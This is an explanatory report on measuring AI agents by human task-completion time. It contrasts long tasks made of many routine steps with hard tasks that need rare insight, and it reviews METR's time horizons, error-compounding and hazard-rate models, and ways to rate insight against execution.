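# Long Tasks and Hard Tasks: Many Easy Steps, Rare Insight, and How AI Systems Fail at Each

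## Why a task can take a skilled person hours

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems now work as agents, which means they carry out whole tasks, such as repairing a program or analysing data, by issuing a series of commands to a computer. Evaluators often describe how much an agent can do by how long the same work would take a skilled person. They use this time, called the task's human completion time, as a scale of difficulty, so a task that takes an engineer six hours ranks above one that takes six minutes.

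A task can take an engineer six hours because it has many steps that she already knows how to do, or because it depends on a single idea that she has to find first. AI systems fail at both kinds of task, but for different reasons, and a remedy for one failure may not help with the other.

### Human hours as a common scale

The best-known measure of this type comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the time people take to complete tasks that an AI system finishes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The team had people and AI agents attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against human completion time, and found the time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-2, a language model from 2019,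 had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Newer systems have reached the limit of what the tasks can measure, and since May 2026 METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace half of the time. This differs from how long an agent can work alone, because agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

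Measuring tasks in hours provides a common unit that people outside the field understand, though test scores are easier to collect. Kwa and colleagues point out that AI systems exhaust each new benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) faster than the last, and that a percentage on a quiz can't be compared directly with a percentage on a set of programming projects. Hours also predict failure fairly well. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) rates computer tasks by the estimated time a skilled user would need, and counts 76.3% of the tasks above two hours as hard for agents, 57.4% of those between thirty minutes and two hours, and 44.4% of those below thirty minutes. The match is imperfect, since nearly half of the tasks that people finish quickly are still hard for agents.

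To time its tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If three people succeed in one, four and sixteen hours, the rating is the cube root of 1 × 4 × 16, or four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be seven. If a task has no successful timed attempt, METR estimates the time. According to its January note, it had to do this for most of the longer tasks.

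### Steps and ideas

A step is a piece of work that the solver already knows how to do. Execution means carrying out steps once the method is known. Insight means finding an idea that the solver does not already have and cannot reach by following a known procedure. These definitions are relative to the solver, so a contest problem that one student cannot solve is an exercise for another who already knows the trick. Opening a lock by trying all thousand combinations requires no insight, however long it takes, because it follows a known procedure.

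From here on, this report uses two invented tasks as examples, each of which takes four hours. In the first, an engineer moves forty linked database tables to a new system. The tables refer to one another, so each order points to a customer and each invoice to an order. She knows both systems and needs six minutes per table, or 240 minutes in total. Nothing in the job is new to her, but an error in any one table spoils the whole result.

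The second task is a puzzle whose solution is twenty lines of code. She can type them in a few minutes, but finding the idea behind them takes her almost four hours. She spends most of that time on approaches that don't work, and after three hours she may have made no visible progress.

Both tasks have the same rating when measured by human completion time. But if a colleague told the engineer the method for each in a sentence, she could solve the puzzle in minutes, while the migration would still take four hours because she already knew how to do it. AI systems also fail at the two tasks differently. A system that fails at the migration has probably made a mistake on a step it usually gets right, and if every table carries the same small risk of error, each additional table lowers the chance of finishing without one. A system that lacks the idea needed for the puzzle may be no closer to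 finding it on the tenth attempt.

The time rating is also less reliable for the puzzle. Over forty tables, fast and slow stretches roughly cancel, so three engineers would probably finish the migration in similar times. On the puzzle, one might need an hour, another four and a third sixteen, while a fourth gives up. The puzzle would still be rated at four hours, because the rating counts only the people who finish. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, particularly long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeed.

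Research on people gives an example of each kind of difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes TaskSense, a method that assigns a difficulty to each small step of a task on a graphical interface and adds them up. The totals correlate strongly with people's completion times. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports on 75 puzzles in which a person infers a rule from examples and then constructs the answer by a sequence of edits. Difficulty, scored by how many attempts people needed, had no relation to the extra steps in those edits (a correlation of −0.01), as one would expect if the hard part was finding the rule.

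### What counts as one long task

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems solved in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. It defines a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Searching ten million words for particular passages doesn't count as one long task either, because a thousand readers could each search ten thousand words.

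The rule excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it, but routine work can still count as one task. If the forty tables weren't linked, the migration wouldn't count, because forty engineers could take one table each and finish in six minutes. Because they are linked, every table that refers to a customer must follow the same decision about how to number customers, so the migration counts as one task. The puzzle also counts, because if a thousand people worked on it at once, each would be attempting the whole puzzle.

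METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such a task can need both many steps and new ideas, and tasks like it vary in how far they can be broken up. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt writes that much software consists of many different things that need doing, which an agent with a good set of tests can fix one at a time. He informally estimates, from his own trials and others' demonstrations, that the 50% horizon for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is around twenty times its length on METR's tasks. Ease of checking accounts for much of the gap, but he treats the need for ideas as a separate dimension, which a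 single figure in hours cannot represent.

METR's sample tasks show how the two kinds of difficulty grow together. The shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer) from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. In the longest, which takes eight hours, the solver has to write custom CUDA kernels (small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors) to speed up a backtesting tool (one that replays trades to see how a strategy would have done). The goal is to make the tool thirty times faster while keeping all its functions.

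The eight-hour task takes 9,600 times as long as the three-second question about file names because it has many more steps and each is harder than recognising a file ending. The engineer has to understand the tool, find what makes it slow, work out which calculations can run in parallel, write the kernels, and test them against the original. A 56-minute task from the same list falls in between. The solver must write a script that converts data from one format to another, and must infer the conversion rules from examples.

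Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks on sixteen signs of "messiness", including novelty, scarce resources and real-time coordination. Longer tasks tended to score higher, and very few short tasks were messy. The enlarged set that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take eight hours or more. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) names the mix of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in the results. So when an agent fails on the eight-hour tasks, an evaluator cannot tell from the failure alone whether there were too many steps or the idea required was too hard.

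### Whether hours measure difficulty

Some critics reject the scale altogether. Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, while Roald Amundsen took about three to traverse the Northwest Passage. Scholl thinks it makes no sense to ask whether Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard, because tasks are difficult in too many ways. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes energy, factoring the first trillion digits of π takes computation, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes science. He doubts that one unit of time can measure all these kinds of difficulty.

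Readers commenting on Scholl's essay gave the usual reply, that METR claims an empirical regularity and offers no theory of difficulty. Human time can predict where systems fail even if it isn't what makes a task hard, and horizons have grown regularly enough to be informative. This seems to me a sound defence of the trend on software tasks, because readers of the data and critics can both check it against each new model. It is a much weaker defence of comparing different kinds of tasks. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that some "long coding tasks" require a person to work out several points creatively and others do not, so success in the category does not show success at the creative part.

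[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "As a defence of the trend" came out garbled. It should read: "As a defence of the trend on software tasks this seems right, and anyone can check it against each new model."]

In Kwa and colleagues' data, too, tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. In two of the hardest for their length, the solver must guess a hidden function, and every probe carries a penalty. The paper attributes this difficulty to poor feedback, though guessing a hidden function also seems to take a good deal of insight. Horizons differ even more between fields. METR's January note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, largely because the systems are poor at interpreting images. Epoch AI (2025), a research institute, repeats an argument that the same method applied to chess would have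 given programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Hours are therefore a usable scale of difficulty within one field and one mix of tasks, but a poor way to compare a migration with a puzzle.

### Knowledge, judgement and waiting

A skilled person may also spend some of the time learning things they need for the task. When METR gave outside contractors repairs to make in its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors had to learn tools that the maintainers used every day. Missing context can also make a short task hard. Epoch AI gives the example of an email that takes a minute to write but depends on a conversation the AI system had no access to.

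Judgement also takes time when several options look reasonable and no test can show which is best. Greenblatt names poor judgement as the biggest obstacle in his attempts to automate small research projects. Some of the time is spent waiting. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a set of computer tasks across five operating systems, people needed the fewest actions on Android (about 46 per task) and the most on macOS (about 89). The Android tasks still took longer, at 207 seconds compared with 165, partly because feedback was slow and applications took time to start.

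### What supervisors can check

The distinction matters most to the people who train AI systems, because training needs reliable labels showing which attempts succeeded. A supervisor can check one moved table in minutes, and can mark a puzzle that she knows how to solve. Long and hard tasks are more difficult to judge. Kwa and colleagues note that success on realistic difficult tasks is often complex enough to need grading by hand, and their graders had trouble with even small repairs. Contractors' scores for the code repairs correlated at only 50 to 60%, compared with 88 to 91% for the maintainers.

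Supervisors therefore train on what they can label and hope that the gains carry over. Greenblatt expresses a version of this hope when he writes that transfer from tasks that use fewer resources "might not be that hard". For the migration, they hope for short-to-long transfer, in which a system that has practiced on one or two tables can repeat what it learned on forty without a mistake. For the puzzle, they hope for easy-to-hard transfer, in which practice on ten-minute puzzles helps a system solve a four-hour one, even though that requires an idea its training never contained.

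## How success falls with length, and what the curve cannot show

The simplest explanation of why AI systems fail more often on longer tasks is that every step carries a small risk of a slip, a chance error in something the system usually gets right. The forty-table migration fits this explanation. If the system moves each table correctly with probability p, it moves all n tables correctly with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.983, it succeeds on a single table 98.3% of the time, on ten tables 84% of the time, and on all forty about 50% of the time.

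The same formula gives the time horizon. Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, that is −0.693 divided by −0.0171, or about 40 steps, which is four hours of the engineer's time at six minutes per table. For 80% it is 13 steps. For 99% it is less than one step, because the system doesn't reach 99% even on a single table.

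When slips are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the slip rate, so halving the slip rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 98.3% to 99.15% would barely show in a test on single tables, but it would raise success on the whole migration from 50% to 71%.

### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this formula famous in 2023 by using it to argue against language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a keynote LeCun gave that July, records the argument. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that such models cannot be repaired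 and that the field needs a different design. The trade outlet PPC Land reports that in September 2025 he was still telling a seminar at New York University that autoregressive models "are doomed".

The formula alone does not support that conclusion, because it sets no lower limit on e. If one token in 1,000 introduced an error that could not be corrected, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. If the rate were just under seven in 100,000, the answer would be right half the time. The formula does not rule out reaching that lower rate through training.

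The argument also assumes that errors are independent, with the same probability at every token, and that the model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra but asks whether these assumptions hold for trained systems whose output is checked by something else. In a 2024 interview recounted in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth.

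If slips cluster in some runs instead of occurring independently, the overall success rate is higher, even when the average slip rate is the same. Suppose the system misreads the database design in half of its runs and then slips on 3.3% of tables, but slips on only 0.1% in the other half. The average is still 1.7%, but the system finishes the migration in 26% of the runs with the misreading and 96% of the others, so overall success is 61% instead of 50%.

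Correcting slips matters far more. The new database may reject an invoice that refers to a missing order, and the system can then go back and repair the table. If it catches 90% of its slips this way, the rate of uncorrected slips falls from 1.7% to 0.17%. The 50% horizon grows from 40 steps to 407, and the system completes the forty-table migration 93% of the time. If it caught every slip, the formula would put no limit on the horizon. Whether real systems could get close to that is disputed, and the question is best considered with the evidence on short-to-long transfer.

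*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, however, that asking a model to reconsider can spoil correct answers, and it recommends counting spoiled answers alongside repaired ones. If the check that catches 90% of slips also ruins 1% of the correct tables, the rate of bad tables rises to about 1.15%. The horizon is then 60 steps, which is one and a half times as long as without the check, instead of ten times. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context, also makes recovery harder.

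### Two agents with the same score

An agent that never slips can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose each task is made up of subtasks drawn at random from a large pool, and the agent can do 98.3% of the pool reliably and the other 1.7% not at all. The agent can then do every subtask in a forty-subtask task about 50% of the time, since 0.983⁴⁰ is again about one half. In this case, longer tasks fail more often because they contain more subtasks, and the time a human takes roughly indicates how many.

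The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given success so far. The slip model treats it as a measure of carelessness, but on this reading, which has come up in discussion of METR's graph, it measures the share of subtasks that the agent cannot do. A rising horizon then means that this share is shrinking, and the agent would improve through practice on those subtasks rather than by taking more care.

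Agent A completes each of a task's forty steps with probability 0.983, so it has about a 50% chance of solving any task. Agent B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score about 50% with one attempt per task, but their results differ when they try each task again. The table also gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all k succeed.

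| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in two attempts (pass@2) | 75% | 50% |
| Success on both attempts (all-2 success) | 25% | 50% |
| At least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) | 99.9% | 50% |

Agent A is worth running several times if the user can recognise a good result and keep the best attempt. Running agent B again wastes money, but a user who knows which half of the tasks it can do can rely on it completely for those. Agent B's failures resemble those on the engineer's puzzle, although B may lack a fact or a tool rather than an idea.

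Real agents fall between the two. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, it would succeed on both of two attempts at the same task 42% of the time, which is closer to B's 50% than to A's 25%.

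These thirds overstate the contrast a little, because METR normally launches only six runs per task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would still succeed in all six runs more than half of the time. But a broader analysis also supports the contrast. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites work by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An average success rate of 50% therefore reflects, in large part, a mix of tasks the agent almost always completes and tasks it almost always fails, which is why repeated attempts also help to diagnose individual failures.

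### Ord's half-life

METR fits a logistic curve, the standard S-shape for success rates, against the logarithm of the time a human would need, and assumes nothing about steps or subtasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposes a simpler curve based on a possible mechanism for failure. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, measured in human time. Success then declines exponentially with task length, as the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample does over time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

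This is the slip model with minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so working a second day doesn't turn a one-day horizon into a two-day horizon. Ord points out that the tasks need not divide into equal steps, since the formula gives the same chance of success for one 60-minute task as for all of six 10-minute ones.

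The model predicts how much a horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in METR's first paper, the measured 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this to be within the margin of error. METR has since revised the estimates, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites figures from March 2026 of about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between these two estimates, which come from the same set of tasks, so this one comparison can hardly confirm or refute the prediction.

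Ord compared his exponential curve with METR's curves for six agents. His curve fit the results better for some agents and worse for others, and about as well overall. He preferred it because it has one adjustable number rather than two, and he called for a formal comparison. He also inferred, more boldly, that agents fail on long tasks because these contain many subtasks that must all succeed, and that current agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The curve is consistent with both claims, but an agent that cannot do 1.7% of subtasks and never fails at the rest would produce the same curve.

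People did not follow the curve. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would leave about 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also gave a more mundane possible explanation, that the graph combines people of different ability, and warned in a footnote that combining tasks of different difficulty could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

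### Hamilton's evidence that the hazard falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with length, to METR's data. The curve is S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, λ sets the scale, and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1, as in Ord's model, rises with length when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. When k is 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

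Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. Zhao reports Hamilton's estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards than older ones at every length, but almost the same shape. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard because every model's shape was significantly below 1. He noted that a better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

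Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven of the models he compared better, and METR's logistic curve fitted seven better, so his evidence does not favour the Weibull. The choice of curve barely affects the 50% horizon but greatly affects the rest of the curve. The table compares three curves with the same four-hour 50% horizon. The Weibull row uses a shape of 0.6, and the logistic row uses the average slope that METR reports for its tasks.

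| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.5 minutes | 77 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 12 seconds | 36 minutes | 20% |
| METR's logistic | 71 seconds | 48 minutes | 23% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard raises the success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. An agent that follows the Weibull curve is three times as likely as a constant-hazard agent to complete a 16-hour task, but it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person seconds. The gap is wider still with Hamilton's fitted curves, where Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because its mechanism is more plausible, but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon, although much useful work requires that level of reliability. METR does not report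 a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Even the estimates of shape are noisy for a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected the fit to give it a low shape value, like that of humans. He was puzzled to find that its value was similar to those of other models.

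### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A numerical example shows how the possibility in Ord's footnote could arise. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. The average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% at two hours, 50% at three, 45% at four and 36% at eight.

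If this average described a single task, the agent would have a 27% chance of failing in the first hour. If it had not already failed, it would have a 20% chance of failing in the second hour, 10% in the fourth, and 5% in the eighth. The hazard seems to fall by more than four-fifths, although it is constant within each task, because the agent tends to fail the hard tasks earlier. Hard tasks make up half of all tasks but only 7% of the successes at four hours, so from then on the curve mostly describes the easy tasks.

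The mixture also has an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes and a 50% horizon of about three hours, a ratio of 0.22. This is close to METR's original ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and even further below 0.32, although Ord's assumption holds exactly for every task in the mixture. Zhao tested this more fully by simulating agents with constant hazards on tasks of varied difficulty. A Weibull fit to the results gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading models.

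Speaking of an agent's "fourth hour" also goes beyond the data. A horizon curve compares an agent's success on tasks that take people three hours with its success on different tasks that take four, rather than following the agent through a single task. To read the difference as a hazard, the analyst has to assume that a four-hour task behaves like a three-hour task that continues for another hour. This might be true of the migration, since its first thirty tables form a shorter version of the same job. The puzzle has no such shorter version, because three hours of failed approaches don't produce part of the solution.

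### What the curve allows and what repeated runs add

Zhao proves a formal version of this warning. He assumes that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and that every task has a Weibull hazard of the same shape, then derives which shapes could produce a given logistic curve. If the curve has a slope of β (in Zhao's units, where a larger number means a steeper fall), the shape can be β or anything larger. For example, a curve with a slope of 0.8 could come from tasks with a falling hazard (shape 0.8), a constant one (shape 1) or a rising one (shape 2), each with a different spread of difficulty. More data of the same type would locate the curve more precisely but would not show which of these hazards produced it.

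A horizon curve therefore sets a minimum for the shape but no maximum. A slope above 1 means the hazard must be rising, but a slope of 1 or less, which occurs when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, also allows a constant hazard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original ratio of 0.25 is almost exactly at the boundary, while the revised ratio of 0.36 would imply a rising hazard. Changes of about five minutes in the two estimates are enough to rule out a constant hazard.

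Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve does not. Under a constant hazard, doing a task twice exposes the agent to as much risk as doing one task twice as long. In the mixture above, the agent succeeds in both of two runs on a three-hour task 39% of the time, the same as its success rate in one run on a six-hour task. The two rates are equal for any mix of difficulties, as long as each task's hazard is constant. If requiring two successes lowers the success rate less than doubling the length does, the hazard must rise with length over at least part of the range.

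When Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older set of tasks, results for all five leading models leaned toward a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid shared faults. For GPT-5, requiring two successes lowered the success rate about as much as making the task 23% longer. Under a constant hazard, the equivalent increase would be 100%. Results from the newer set are less clear. Three of the five leading models with enough data also leaned toward a rising hazard, but none of ten models did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had timed.

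Zhao also cites a measurement by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that agrees with the older set. The horizon for succeeding in all four runs is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run. With a constant hazard it would be four times shorter, and for agent B it would be no shorter.

Two mechanisms could explain such results. The hazard may really rise during a task, as it would if errors compounded. Or tasks may become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people, so that beyond some length an agent can no longer do them. Agent B is the extreme case, since if it succeeds at a task once, it will always succeed at it again. Zhao does not choose between the explanations and proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths. METR's data do not include such tests.

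The theorem is better supported than the reanalysis because it rests on established results in survival analysis. The reanalysis assumes, among other things, that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length, and METR's finding that longer tasks tend to be messier gives some reason to doubt this. It is also a preprint by a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the derivation and drafting and reports having personally checked the proofs and results. But even without the reanalysis, there is reason to doubt that the hazard falls, because the two-speed mixture shows that Hamilton's fits could come from tasks with constant hazards.

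### Where human time stops predicting failure

All of these analyses assume that longer tasks are harder for agents, which is true only in some fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares nine benchmarks by how much the odds of success fall when a task's length doubles. On METR's software tasks, the odds fall by a factor of about 1.8 on average. If every task had the same constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure per unit of length, the factor would be between 2.4 and 3 near a 50% success rate. One would expect the smaller drop if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

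Length predicts failure more strongly on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. METR suspects that the hard problems there are harder for reasons besides length. If so, a steep curve can arise because longer problems need better ideas, and it doesn't show that agents are making mistakes on the additional steps.

On questions about videos, success falls only slowly with length. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend, METR calculates that success would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger effect, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Success fell by less than one percentage point each time the length of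 the needed footage doubled, and the result was compatible with no effect. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps, since the question stays about the same size. These figures use video length rather than the time people need to answer, so they may understate how strongly success depends on that time.

The link between human time and model failure can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time predicted the failures of the older GPT-4 Turbo well but those of Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, its remaining errors may come from faulty answer keys or particular gaps in knowledge, which have little to do with time. METR excludes benchmarks where most models' odds of success fall by a factor of less than 1.28 per doubling of human time, because a time horizon means little there.

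The relationship between task length and difficulty is uneven even within METR's software tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This plateau would not appear if tasks differed only in their number of identical steps.

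A horizon curve shows roughly the task length at which success on a given mix of tasks drops to one half and how sharply it drops, but not whether an agent failed through slips or because it lacked an ability. The curve would look the same for a company whose agent sometimes botches long migrations as for one whose agent reliably does some tasks and can't do others at all.

### The state of METR's measurements

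The curve's position is less certain than its rate of movement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis included failed human attempts, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

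The latest addition in the August copy of METR's tracker was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, the updated plot includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

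The longer tasks extend the curve's range, but estimated times may make its shape harder to interpret. In Zhao's analysis of the earlier data, the evidence for a rising hazard already depended on whether the task times were measured from people or estimated by METR.

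## Sorting tasks by kind before testing a model

Before running any model, an evaluator can learn which kind of difficulty her tasks contain if she can split the time people take on each one into hours spent finding the method and hours spent carrying it out. The split is useful because a horizon curve doesn't show whether an agent failed because it made a slip or because it lacked an idea. To estimate it, she can ask experts, give some solvers the key idea and time the rest of their work, or look at how widely people's times vary.

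### Asking experts

In FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, experts rate the two kinds of difficulty separately. The problems typically take specialists hours or days. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the mathematicians who write the problems estimate the background knowledge, creative insight and execution time each one requires, and other mathematicians assess the difficulty ratings during peer review. A single grade would not distinguish a problem that needs one clever idea from one that needs an afternoon of programming.

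To split a task's hours between insight and execution, an evaluator should ask for both in hours, so that they add up to the completion time. The engineer's table migration would get zero hours for insight and four for execution. The puzzle would get perhaps three and three-quarter hours for insight and a quarter of an hour for execution. Background needs its own scale, such as the level of education required, because the solver acquired it before the clock started. If she lacks it, the hours she spends learning will look like insight or execution, as happened with the contractors who repaired METR's code.

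*ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for 14,056 research questions that AI agents extracted from papers and lists of open problems. A problem can be hard because it needs specialised concepts (knowledge), thinking that departs from existing approaches (novelty), or long, calculation-heavy reasoning (procedural difficulty). These correspond roughly to background, insight and execution. To rate problems on these three scales, the team drew 90 from each of five datasets and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, compare 1,000 pairs on all three. They converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Their own dataset scored about 400 points higher than the others on every scale. In chess, a player with that lead would be expected to score about ten points in eleven games.

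These ratings can rank datasets, but they can't be used to split a task because they don't include hours. The gap is similar on all three scales, which may mean that research problems are harder in every respect, or that GPT-5-mini's three ratings mostly reflect one overall impression. Nobody can settle this by timing solvers, since the team lists 59% of the problems as open and only 8% as solved. As a second check, Son and colleagues measured how much text two other models produced per problem, and found about 17 times as much for the research problems as for the easiest dataset. But answer length, like human hours, combines searching with execution.

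*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its AI agents rewrite mathematics problems to make them harder, and the added difficulty must lie in the "Burden of Discovery", meaning how hard it is to identify the key insight. A checking agent compares each new problem with the original on a five-point scale. It rejects problems that score 1, because the solution is no harder, or 2, because they only add tedious calculation. A score of 3 means the standard approach no longer works, and higher scores go to problems where the usual tricks mislead the solver. By this rule, extending the migration from forty tables to eighty would score 2, although it doubles the hours. Changing the puzzle so that its well-known trick fails could score 3 or more, even if the final program stayed at twenty lines.

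Guo and colleagues are unusual in measuring whether people and a model agree on such ratings. On 145 problems, the human score and GPT-5.2's matched exactly 79.3% of the time and differed by at most one point 95.9% of the time. This agreement is less impressive because the scores covered a narrow range. The average human scores ran from about 3.4 to 4.6, depending on which model had written the problems, so most scores must have been 3, 4 or 5. Two raters choosing among those three at random would be within a point of each other 78% of the time. Few problems can have been near the boundary between 2 and 3, which separates labour from insight and matters most for sorting. The human raters also wrote the paper. Son and colleagues paid four doctoral students to review their problems, but asked them whether the problem statements were complete, not how hard the problems were. They could not measure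 agreement between reviewers, because the only two reviews filed under the same problem number described different problems.

Raters who have seen the solution are also at a disadvantage, because an idea looks obvious once someone has stated it. FrontierMath has problem writers rate their own problems, and Code2Math gives its checking agent the solutions along with the problems. Both kinds of rater could underestimate the time a newcomer would spend on approaches that fail. Having raters attempt the problem for half an hour and write down their estimates before they read the solution would partly correct for this.

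Raters also disagree because a step that requires insight from one expert may be recall for another. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* gives an example from the AIME, an American mathematics contest that allows about twelve minutes per problem. Its author, who has helped choose contest problems, finds the main idea almost always obvious after seeing enough similar problems, and the difficulty is calculating correctly in time. A newcomer would count most of the same twelve minutes as insight. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that some FrontierMath problems require the solver to adapt rather obscure knowledge. A specialist who remembers the result needs less insight than a generalist who must rediscover it. Raters therefore need to state whose time they are dividing. For a model trained on thousands of contest solutions,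 an experienced contestant is probably the better guide.

Peer review may not remove these errors. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample found mistakes in about one FrontierMath problem in twenty. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that an update released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If reviewers can miss that many flaws in problems with definite answers, their estimates of how long an idea takes to find should have wide margins of error.

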